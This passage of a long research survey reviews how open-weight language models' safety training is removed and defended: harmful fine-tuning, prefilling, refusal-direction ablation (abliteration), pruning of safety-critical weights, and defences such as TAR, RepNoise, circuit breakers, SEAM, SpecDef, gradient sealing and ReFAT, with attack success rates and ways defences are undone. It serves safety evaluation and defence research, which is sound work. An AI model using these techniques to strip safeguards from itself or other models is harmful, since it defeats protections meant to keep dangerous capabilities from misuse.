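This also explains why fine-tuning works so quickly. The chat model gives the opening tokens of a harmful answer the lowest probability, so they have the highest loss and produce the largest adjustments. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Someone who runs the model on their own machine may not need to train it, because they can write the first few tokens of the answer themselves.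 In the same study, this raised the share of harmful answers from almost none to more than half.

Both models are old and small, and refusals don't have to be this shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested safety training that proceeds in stages. Across three models, this training suppressed the tokens of harmful answers about three times as strongly as a standard method did, and the improvement extended well into the answer. The models also better resisted attacks that supply the opening of a harmful answer. This is good evidence that developers can make refusals deeper, but it does not show that deeper refusals survive further training.

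Refusal also seems to depend on a small part of the network. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each weight in two Llama 2 chat models mattered for refusing harmful requests and, separately, for ordinary tasks. About 3% of the weights mattered for refusal but not much for ordinary tasks. Setting those weights to zero raised the attack success rate from 0 to more than 90%, while the models' scores on ordinary tasks barely changed.

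One defence is to find the weights responsible for refusal and lock them. Wei and colleagues tried this by keeping the safety-critical weights fixed during fine-tuning, but it helped only against small amounts of training. They suspect that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original mechanism instead of dismantling it. Anyone who downloads the model can also unlock the weights. In this case, interpretability research explained fairly well why the safeguard was fragile but did not make it stronger.

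### Releasing knowledge and teaching skills

A model that has lost its refusals through ablation can only use the knowledge and skills it already had. Fine-tuning can add to them, as it did for the small Qwen models in *Ablating Safety*.

Teaching a model a skill requires much more than removing its refusals does. Ten examples may be enough to make a model compliant, because it can already answer. To make it better at something, an attacker needs correct examples of that skill or tasks whose results can be reliably checked. These are scarce in the most dangerous subjects, and a novice cannot easily tell good ones from bad. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question how much this hinders attackers in practice.

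Arditi and colleagues thought ablation added little for anyone able to fine-tune, and prices support that view for the narrower task of removing refusals. Ablating a 70-billion-parameter model with their method cost less than $5, and *Badllama 3* put the cost of fine-tuning at half that.

Ablation was more useful to people who could not fine-tune a model themselves, but they could also have downloaded one that someone else had fine-tuned. None of the gains in new skills described here came from interpretability.

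### Tampering as a way to measure capability

A tester who only writes prompts can show that a model is dangerous but can't easily show that it is safe, because a better prompt might have produced a harmful answer. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether attacks on the weights and activations would give a more reliable estimate of a model's harmful capabilities. They borrowed the idea from engineering, where designers test a structure under greater loads than they expect it to carry.

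In their main experiment, the researchers applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, each intended to remove hazardous biological knowledge, and saved eight versions of the model from each method. An unlearned model published by another team brought the total to 65. They attacked every model in 11 ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt. The other six tampered with the model by disturbing its activations, deleting weights or fine-tuning it on either biology papers or unrelated text. A multiple-choice test then measured how much of the knowledge had returned.

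The most successful unlearning method lowered Llama 3's score on the biology test from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would produce on questions with four options. The best prompt attack raised the score to only 28%, so a tester who used only prompts would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack brought the score back to 66%.

Fine-tuning on biology papers probably uncovers what the model already knew rather than teaching it the answers, because the attacks used so little training. None took more than 16 gradient steps or 128 examples, and a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. Only one method mostly withstood fine-tuning, and its models had lost much of their ability to write fluently.

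Che and colleagues then compared the attacks using principal component analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying patterns in a large table of results. Three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the 11 attacks worked across the 65 models. If the attacks had exploited unrelated weaknesses, it would have taken many more patterns to account for that much variation. This suggests that a model's resistance to one attack is some evidence of its resistance to others, including attacks not yet invented.

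Some kinds of tampering, such as deleting weights or fine-tuning on harmless text, tended to work best on the same models as prompt attacks, so they can help testers predict which models are vulnerable. Fine-tuning on biology papers was less useful for prediction but gave an upper estimate of how well prompt attacks would work. The better of two such fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. To make the test harder, the UK AI Security Institute contributed a prompt attack and kept its details from the researchers building the defences. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65 models.

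Adding tampering results also modestly improved the researchers' predictions of each model's worst result under prompt attacks. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results rose from 0.77 to 0.83.

All 65 models came from one small model, which is a serious limitation. In a second experiment, on nine models trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning was again stronger than prompts, but nine were too few to establish whether results from one predicted results from the other. Prompts and tampering may also work through different mechanisms in other models.

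In the talk *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper (2025) argued that the developer of a closed model should fine-tune it as a test, even if no customer will ever be able to. If a harmful capability doesn't appear under fine-tuning, prompts are unlikely to bring it out. The developer of an open-weight model has a more direct reason to run this test, since attackers will be able to fine-tune the model in the same way. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, provides open-source software for measuring the "safety gap", the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them.

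These tests require white-box access or a fine-tuning service, but most don't require interpretability. Deleting weights and disturbing activations use some knowledge of a model's internals. But the strongest attacks in the study used ordinary fine-tuning, so defenders have benefited from the same general-purpose method as attackers.

### OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, August 2025) is the most detailed public account of a developer attacking its own model before release. OpenAI tried to make its open-weight gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could train the model further but could not build a comparable one from scratch.

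The researchers mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the more successful kinds of attempt are made more likely. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to almost zero, and its general abilities were unaffected. They then trained it in the two subjects.

For biology, the model learned to use a web browser while answering questions, some from specialists. It also practised finding errors in laboratory protocols, because early tests showed that it was furthest behind human experts at this task. The researchers compared the trained model with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed o3 that did not refuse. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability threshold, which in biology is the point where a model can give novices meaningful help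 in creating a known biological threat.

The training raised the biology scores considerably. On a set of long-form questions about biological threats, the ordinary gpt-oss scored close to zero because it refused to answer, and the altered version did better than the human expert baseline. The altered version still fell short of experts at finding errors in protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology benchmarks and did worse on the other three. On four outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

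The training did little to improve the model's performance in cybersecurity. The model practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program, but its score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error. In simulated networks where an attack takes many steps, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints. Other ways of improving the model's performance added at most four points. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching source code in private, but would be hard to hide on a live system.

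Most of the biology gain came from removing refusals and from the browser. In cybersecurity, the original model had never refused the test tasks, so removing refusals could not help, and browsing rarely did. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively in those areas. So even a well-funded attempt to teach gpt-oss new skills mainly let it use skills it already had. In principle, ablation and a browser might have achieved much of the same result, although Wallace and colleagues did not test that.

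OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High capability in either subject. The company also asked whether the release would significantly advance open models' biology capabilities. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

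The comparison with other open models probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not give those models the same training. But a patient attacker with better data might have got further than the researchers did, since their training sets were fairly small, their tools were basic, and they did not try further pretraining on the hazardous texts that OpenAI had filtered out. The tests also covered only two of the three subjects in OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities. The researchers left out the third, AI self-improvement, because they thought the model was far from the threshold.

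METR (2025), an independent evaluation organisation, reviewed OpenAI's methods before release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR judged that OpenAI fully carried out five of the six most urgent. The sixth was to provide clear criteria for when a model counts as High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not disclose them, even to METR. Readers can therefore compare gpt-oss with o3, but they can't tell how close either came to the level at which OpenAI would have withheld the weights.

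METR's role was also limited. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI approved the published account and considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

### Pre-release tests in 2026

After OpenAI's study, Thinking Machines Lab ran a similar test before releasing its open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives Inkling's release date as 15 July 2026.

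Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and tested them on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. The altered models gave no new help on these tasks and performed about as well as existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested the models before release, and one of them, FAR.AI, covered the same topics. The company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk. It acknowledged that refusals are not a lasting safeguard for an open-weight model, so its case for release depended on what the models could do without them.

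As described, this test was easier to pass than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines trained its models to comply but does not mention training them to become better at biology or hacking. The test therefore measured the skills Inkling had on release more than those an expert team could add. The gpt-oss results suggest that this difference may not matter much for a model that has already had extensive training, but they cover only one model, from 2025. The company's account also gives no scores, so outsiders cannot judge how close the comparison was.

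Knowledge that developers try to keep out of specialised models may also be recoverable. Scale, an AI data and evaluation company, worked with SecureBio and several academic partners on tests for this in open-weight biology models such as Evo 2, which works with genetic sequences. The tests use fine-tuning and probes to check whether the knowledge can still be recovered.

Both OpenAI and Thinking Machines relied heavily on marginal risk. If every developer does this, each release can look acceptable while the total risk keeps growing. Suppose an open model scores 40 on a test of some dangerous capability, and each new open model scores two points more than the last. No single release adds much, but after ten the score is 60. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. Thinking Machines likewise says that not extending the most dangerous capabilities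 available is important but not sufficient.

Reassuring cybersecurity test results can quickly go out of date. In August 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could get through OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. By April 2026, Thinking Machines notes, Anthropic had reported that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers and had written working exploits without human guidance. The first developer to consider publishing the weights of a model with such skills will have no equally capable open model to compare it with.

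## Training models to resist fine-tuning

A developer can learn how dangerous its model would be without safeguards by removing them before release. Some researchers have tried to stop attackers from removing them, by training the model so that later fine-tuning fails, slows down or ruins the model. This is difficult because attackers use the same training software as everyone else, and much of the value of open weights comes from people adapting them. A good defence would block harmful fine-tuning but allow other kinds, and it would have to work even though the attacker controls the model file.

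### Simulating the attacker

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which rehearses the attack during training. They start with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or unlearning. In an inner loop, they copy the current weights θ and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps as an attacker would. They measure how dangerous the attacked copy has become. Then, in an outer loop, they adjust the original weights so that the next attacked copy will be less dangerous, and repeat this for up to 750 rounds. The objective is to find the weights θ that minimise

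λ₁ · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over different attacks. L_TR is a loss that is low when the attacked copy is still safe. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much resistance counts relative to ordinary ability. The second loss protects that ability:

L_retain(θ) = E[ L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² ]

L_LM is the usual next-token loss on harmless text x. The other term penalises any change in the model's residual stream activations on that text, h(x), from their values before the resistance training began, h₀(x).

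The objective has two levels because attack(θ) is the result of a training run. Working out exactly how each original weight affects the outcome of 64 training steps would take a lot of computation, so Tamirisa and colleagues treat the attack as adding a fixed amount to the weights. They calculate the gradient at the attacked copy and apply it to the original model.

The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When trained to maximize the attacker's loss, the model learned to make that loss spike for the first few steps of an attack, after which it fell. Training for high entropy, which keeps the attacked copy uncertain about every next token of hazardous text, eventually worked for the whole simulated attack.

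Researchers tested TAR on Llama 3 8B against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. They measured hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, on which random guessing would score about 25%.

| Subject | Undefended model | TAR before attack | TAR after attack | Best other method after attack | General knowledge, undefended and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 61.3 | 67.3, 54.7 |
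| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 44.3 | 68.2, 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 41.3 | 68.2, 60.7 |

*Percentage of questions answered correctly. Figures after attack are averages over all attacks.*

TAR resisted attacks that defeated every other method, but it lowered general knowledge scores by 10.6 points on average. Attacks that used low-rank adapters or learning rates unlike those in the simulated attacks succeeded more often, which suggests that the model had partly learned to resist the particular attacks it was trained on.

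The version of TAR meant to protect refusals was much less effective. After five fine-tuning attacks, the average attack success rate was 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama 3 model. The model's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### Disrupting harmful representations

Other defences change the activations that harmful text produces. Representation noising (RepNoise), which Domenic Rosati and others introduced in 2024, trains the model so that its activations on harmful questions and answers look like random noise at every layer. This is meant to remove the information that fine-tuning could use to restore harmful behaviour. Its developers reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples. They tested only fine-tuning, within a limited range of learning rates, and acknowledged that high rates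 could break the defence.

Circuit breakers, also called representation rerouting, push the activations for harmful inputs to right angles to what they were in the original model. If a request gets past the model's refusal, this disrupts the computation that would have produced a harmful answer. The method has almost no effect on ordinary use. The circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 8B scored 8.0 for conversation in Tamirisa and colleagues' tests, and it resisted jailbreak prompts well. But after fine-tuning, its attack success rate was 84.8%, higher than the 72.5% for the model with no added defence. RepNoise did little better, at 74.5%, though that model was built on the older Llama 2 7B.

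Both methods control where the activations lie when the developer publishes the model, but they don't directly limit how quickly further training can move them.

### Making harmful training backfire

A self-destructing model is one that loses its general ability when someone fine-tunes it for harm. SEAM, a 2025 method, does this by linking two gradients. One, g_h, comes from the loss on harmful answers, and the other, g_b, from the loss on harmless ones. The developer trains the model to minimise their cosine similarity:

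cos(g_h, g_b) = (g_h · g_b) / (‖g_h‖ ‖g_b‖)

The cosine similarity of two gradients is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Let g_h be the gradient of the attacker's loss on harmful answers and g_b the gradient of the harmless loss. An attacker's step changes the weights by −η g_h, where η is the learning rate, and so changes the harmless loss by about −η (g_h · g_b). Suppose g_h is (1, 0) and g_b is (−0.8, 0.6). Their dot product is −0.8, so a step with η = 0.1 raises the harmless loss by about 0.08. Each such step towards harmful answers also makes the model worse at harmless tasks.

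SEAM also raises the loss on harmful answers directly, and trains on refusals to keep the model stable. It moderately reduces the model's ability. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that SEAM lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on a broad knowledge test from 68% to 63%, and raised refusals of harmless requests from 0.1% to 2.6%. However, SEAM's penalty only applies to someone who takes gradient steps, and removing a refusal direction doesn't involve any.

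### Slowing training down

A further approach is to make training impractically slow. For a simple loss of ½Lθ², where L is the curvature, one step of gradient descent gives

θ′ = (1 − ηL) θ

If ηL is greater than 2, θ grows at every step and training diverges. Higher curvature therefore forces the attacker to use a smaller learning rate, and below some point the updates are so small that they are lost to rounding.

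*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle in a method called SpecDef, which greatly enlarges the effect of a few layers and adds other layers that cancel the change. For example, SpecDef would replace a layer that multiplies its input by 2 with one that multiplies by 20,000, followed by one that multiplies by 0.0001. The output is the same, but raising the second multiplier by 0.0001 now doubles the output. In a real model, SpecDef enlarges a weight matrix's largest singular values, which measure how much the matrix stretches inputs in the directions it stretches most.

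With SpecDef's multiplier set to 10,000, fine-tuning to restore hazardous biology knowledge wrecked Llama 3.1 8B at every learning rate tested, and training with adapters did the same to gpt-oss-20b. Fine-tuning Llama on harmful requests and answers was harder to stop. At the same multiplier, some runs did not diverge at four of the five learning rates, and only a multiplier of 1 million wrecked every run. Three training algorithms designed to cope with difficult curvature failed to overcome the defence at high enough multipliers. The edit changed ordinary ability scores by at most a point and took less than 15 seconds on gpt-oss-20b. Its main drawback is that it blocks all training, so nobody can adapt the model for harmless purposes either.

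The same paper proves that an attacker who understands the defence can undo it. In the simple example, the attacker could multiply the two numbers back together. The proof covers the broader class of methods that slow training by enlarging the singular values of the weights. An attacker can spread a multiplier of M over k layers, so that each layer has a multiplier of only M^(1/k). With three layers, a multiplier of 1,000,000 becomes 100 in each. The model grows in proportion to k, while the defender has to make M many times larger to force the attacker to add each extra layer. Under fairly standard assumptions, Rosati and colleagues also show that enlarging the singular values is the only way for a defender to raise the curvature without limit while leaving the model's behaviour unchanged.

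The researchers measured how much extra memory and time an attacker would need to overcome the defense on a model with 360 million parameters. With every layer defended at a multiplier of 10 million, the attacker had to enlarge the model to 5.0 billion parameters. Memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. The researchers conclude that controlling the speed of training cannot guarantee security, although it may prevent accidents and deter attackers with little skill or computing power.

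### Gradient sealing

Gradient sealing, published in September 2026, tries to block training on one forbidden subject while leaving other training possible. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a model can score badly on a subject and still learn it quickly, because suppressing its answers does not change the gradients that new training data will produce.

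Many current models contain gates inside each layer. A gate multiplies its weights by the layer's input h to get a number u, then passes u through a function φ called SiLU. The gradient for the gate's weights is

c · φ′(u) · h

where φ′(u) is the slope of the function at u, and c covers the rest of the calculation. The slope is 0.5 when u is 0 but only about −0.002 when u is −8. If u is far below zero, almost no gradient gets through and the gate's weights barely change.

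To choose which gates to close, the researchers fine-tune a disposable copy of the model on the forbidden subject and record the gates where u rises most. They then go back to the original weights and train with a penalty on those gates:

L_seal = E[ max(0, u − τ)² ]

The threshold τ is negative, and the penalty is zero once u is below it. Two more terms suppress forbidden answers and preserve ordinary ability.

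After an attack by full-parameter fine-tuning, the sealed model answered 34.1% of biosecurity questions correctly, compared with 65.4% for the undefended one. But a model trained with RMU, an unlearning method from 2024, scored 34.8% in the same test. Tamirisa and colleagues' attacks had raised the score of a different RMU-trained model back to 64.9% on average. The attack in the sealing study, which used a single learning rate, was therefore probably mild.

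The researchers also tested whether sealing could stop a model from learning new facts about invented authors. They recorded the highest score the attacker reached while keeping the model useful. Sealing lowered this score from 50.1 to 27.9 for Llama 3.2 1B and made no real difference for Qwen3.5-9B (98.5 and 98.4). For Llama 3.1 8B, the attacker scored higher on the sealed model (86.2) than on the undefended one (53.7). On Qwen3.5-2B, sealing reduced the slopes of the chosen gates by only about 24% on forbidden text, so most of the gradient still got through, which may help explain the uneven results. The sealed models kept at least 95% of their ordinary ability, and the three that the researchers fine-tuned on harmless data could still learn from it.

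### Small changes that reverse the results

Defenders usually test their own methods, and those tests have not held up well. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-ran the original evaluations of RepNoise and TAR using the defended models and the developers' released code. Their only change to the RepNoise evaluation was to shuffle the order of the fine-tuning examples. They ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the defended model about as harmful as the undefended Llama 2 7B. The published result was within the range they observed, but an attacker who fails can run the attack again.

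TAR also failed under some random seeds. Results for the two defences changed, sometimes drastically, when Qi and colleagues used a different implementation of the same training method, slightly altered the fine-tuning configuration, or changed the prompt format in the final test. The version of the TAR paper they examined claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but the later version, which cites their critique, claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

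Qi and colleagues compare a good durability claim to the rating on a safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that the safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but does not cover other tools or longer attacks. Most claims for tamper-resistant models had no such limits, or had limits that readers could easily miss.

Rosati and colleagues later attacked ten earlier defences at different learning rates, all on versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They counted the training steps needed to raise the score on biosecurity questions above 60%.

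| Defence | Steps at the lowest learning rate | Steps at four higher rates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 10 to 30 |
| Circuit breakers | 300 | 23 to 33 |
| RepNoise | more than 510 | 30 to 40 |
| TAR | more than 510 | 66 to 126 |

Tested only at the lowest rate, TAR and RepNoise would have looked highly durable. At every other rate, RepNoise and circuit breakers added very little to the attacker's work, while TAR multiplied it by roughly three to seven.

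### Attacks that need no training

Most of these defences assume that the attacker will fine-tune. Kuo and colleagues tested two attacks that don't involve fine-tuning and that anyone with the weights can use. The attacker either removes a refusal direction (abliteration) or writes the opening words of the model's answer (prefilling). The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of harmful requests.

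| Requests | Defence | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None | 13 | 20 | 85 | 86 |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 | 28 |
| AdvBench | None | 5 | 10 | 97 | 99 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 | 88 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 | 43 |
| HarmBench | None | 7 | 11 | 97 | 98 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 | 87 |
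| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 | 38 |

*Attack success rate, in per cent. "None" is the ordinary refusal-trained model.*

SEAM gave almost no protection against abliteration. TAR did better, but its figures call for some caution. Elsewhere in the paper, the same attack on TAR succeeds on 68% of AdvBench requests and 77% of HarmBench requests, which is hard to reconcile with the 62% and 33% here. TAR also lowered the model's score on the broad knowledge test from 68% to 47%, so some of its apparent safety may come from the model being worse at answering any request. Kuo and colleagues also trained TAR against simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps, compared with 64 in the original.

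The abliteration figures are high partly because the researchers tried 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as answered if any of them worked. With a single version, chosen in advance using other requests, the success rate against SEAM was 58% on BeaverTails and 84% on AdvBench, but only 8% on HarmBench. With ten versions, the HarmBench rate rose to 93%. An attacker can easily try ten versions, so SEAM's good result against a single edit on HarmBench is not very reassuring. Against TAR, a single edit had a success rate of only 6% on BeaverTails, barely higher than with no attack.

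In a further experiment, Kuo and colleagues compared fine-tuning with abliteration and added their own defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). ART works like TAR, except that the simulated attack in the inner loop is an abliteration.

| Defence | Success of fine-tuning | Success of abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 99 |
| SEAM | 73.4 | 98 |
| TAR | 50.4 | 83 |
| ART | 76.8 | 65 |
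| SEAM and ART | 73.6 | 78 |
| TAR and ART | 43.0 | 67 |

*Attack success rate on BeaverTails, in per cent, for Llama 3.1 8B.*

ART helped against abliteration but not against fine-tuning. The other defences, which also included RepNoise, Vaccine and Booster, lowered the success rate of fine-tuning by between 1 and 26 points and remained vulnerable to abliteration. Training a model to resist one attack seems to give it only limited resistance to others. Abliteration's success rate against TAR was also far higher than in the first experiment, at 83% compared with 26%, on the same base model and the same set of requests. Its success rate against the undefended model rose too, from 85% to 99%, so the two set-ups clearly differed, but that increase accounts for only a small part of the gap.

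A separate 2026 workshop paper, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, reached a similar result with other models. It tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small model whose developers had built safety into its pretraining, and a Llama model with a self-destructing safeguard. Refusal ablation substantially increased harmful answers, as did a malicious system prompt combined with prefilling. The paper recommends that developers test prompts, activations and weights separately before release. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, a workshop version of Kuo and colleagues' study, says current defences have "not moved beyond shallow alignment".

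### Standard tests

Each of these studies used its own attacks and measures, which makes the defences hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applied the same nine attacks to 21 open-weight models of up to about 8 billion parameters. Eight of the attacks fine-tuned the model, two of them on harmless data, and the ninth disturbed its activations. For each combination of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 configurations and kept the one that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on a knowledge test by more than 10%. Without that limit, the search sometimes produced models that complied with everything but had lost most of their ability. In one such case, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 59% to 18%.

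An automatic judge scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly they complied. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B that already had a defence, such as circuit breakers or TAR. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, the largest improvement. However, the TAR model scored only about 18% on the knowledge test before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. CRL, an extension of circuit breakers, made the model somewhat safer after harmless fine-tuning (0.26 instead of 0.35) but did not change the average score under deliberate attack.

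Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three base models. Four changed average harmfulness under deliberate attack by no more than 0.04 on the two chat models. Two others cut the Llama models' knowledge scores to between 7% and 9% but still left harmfulness at 0.70 or above. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, follow a model throughout an attack instead of testing it only at the end. They fine-tune it for 500 steps and stop every 100 to measure two things. Safety, S, is the share of biosecurity questions it gets wrong, and capability, C, is its average score on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral combines them over an attack of T steps:

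TRI = ∫₀ᵀ S(t) · C(t) dt

A perfect score would be 1 when scaled to the length of the attack. Multiplying S by C prevents a ruined model from scoring well. For example, a model with S = 0.9 and C = 0.2 gets 0.18, while one with S = 0.5 and C = 0.6 gets 0.30.

Of 11 models, Microsoft's small Phi-3 Mini scored highest, at 0.358, although it had no special defence. Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations during safety training, scored 0.321, barely above the 0.316 for an undefended Llama 3.1 8B. Circuit breakers scored 0.297. TAR came last at 0.145 (the paper's text gives 0.161), because it kept the model safe by removing almost all of its general ability.

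The ranking is rough because each test had only 100 questions and the undefended Llama is slightly newer than the defended ones. It also measures safety by how little biology a model knows, so a defence meant to preserve refusals gets little credit, and a small model that never knew much can do well. That measure suits TAR, which its developers designed to restrict this kind of knowledge. TAR's collapse agrees with Hossain and colleagues' findings.

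### Whether raising the cost is enough

Defenders can reply that a safeguard doesn't have to be unbreakable to be useful, because fewer people will remove it if doing so takes more time, money and skill. Qi and colleagues accept that the defences they broke may still make attacks harder in some cases.

The case for these defences is strongest for accidents and weak attacks. Hossain and colleagues tested a weak attack with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data, which is closer to what might happen to a business that trains on a badly filtered dataset. After they tuned Booster against this attack, harmfulness on Qwen3-8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07. A defence like that could keep safeguards working for people who never meant to remove them. Against a full-strength attack, the same tuning left harmfulness at 0.82 or higher.

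Fine-tuning is cheap for deliberate attackers, and TAR adds little to the cost. *Badllama 3* estimated that fine-tuning away the refusals of an 8-billion-parameter model costs less than $0.50. If TAR multiplies the work by seven, the cost is still less than $3.50. The comparison is loose, since restoring hazardous knowledge is a different task from removing refusals, but these amounts would have to be too low by a factor of hundreds before the real cost deterred a serious attacker. The defender needs far more computation. At one full attack per round, 750 rounds of 64 steps require 48,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning, which add roughly a hundred steps to the attacker's work. The defense also makes the model somewhat less capable for every user.

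SpecDef offers defenders a better trade-off. It is quick to apply and preserves the model's ordinary abilities, except that the model becomes harder to train. To undo it, the attacker needed nearly six times the memory. That hardly matters for a model that fits on a laptop, but for one with hundreds of billions of parameters it could mean renting a much larger cluster. Rosati and colleagues did not test the full attack at that scale. SpecDef also leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so there is no obvious reason it would hinder someone who removes the refusals by ablation.

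The need for skill may be the barrier to tampering that falls fastest. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* points out that an attacker can use another AI model to help with the engineering, which leaves cost as the main obstacle. It describes the existing barriers as "still frighteningly low". Because modified copies circulate, only the first person to remove a model's safeguards has to pay.

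## Training refusals to survive ablation

ART, which simulates abliteration during training, is one of about ten published defences that build on the discovery of the refusal direction. Once researchers knew that abliteration removes this direction, they could train a model to refuse without it or make it harder for an attacker to find. One recent defence lets the attacker remove the refusals but makes the resulting answers unreliable. Most of these methods work well against the attack they were designed for, but much less well against an attacker who adapts. There is hardly any evidence on how they perform against attacks that don't estimate a direction at all.

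### Practising without the refusal direction

In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) first ran four kinds of jailbreak prompt attack on three chat models. They found that successful prompts moved a request's activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When they reset the component along that direction to its usual value for harmful requests, the attacks mostly stopped working. Ablating the refusal direction therefore looked like a way to simulate many different attacks with little computation.

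Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) fine-tunes a model on harmful requests paired with refusals. For some of these requests, the training software removes the refusal direction from the model's activations, so the model can lower its loss only by producing the refusal from the remaining information. The software recalculates the direction every few steps because training changes the activations. The training data also includes harmless requests to keep the model from learning to refuse everything.

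| Model | No added training | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3 | 50.8 | 10.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6 | 70.0 | 21.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8 | 44.2 | 18.8 |

*Attack success rate under ablation, in per cent.*

Ordinary refusal training used the same examples without the ablation, so most of the improvement on Llama and Mistral came from training with the ablation. The ReFAT version of Llama answered 97.6% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, about the same as before ReFAT training. That figure may be too high, because the training data included other prompts from the same test.

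*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) describes a similar method that randomly removes one fixed direction during training. It also trains the model to return to a refusal after the opening words of a harmful answer. Young reports that attack success fell by about 95%. Ablating too rarely left the model poorly prepared for attacks, and ablating too often made it refuse harmless requests.

ART goes further in simulating the attacker by searching for the layer where ablation does the most damage. But when Kuo and colleagues tried it on a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, abliteration still succeeded on 49% of requests, down from 93%. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a much lower average attack success rate of 2.5% across four models, compared with 5.5% to 22.4% for the other defences it tested. Its method trains against refusal directions found by gradient search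 instead of by subtracting averages. It had the lowest attack success rate on three of the four models when the attacker subtracted averages, but on only two when the attacker also used gradient search.

### Longer refusals

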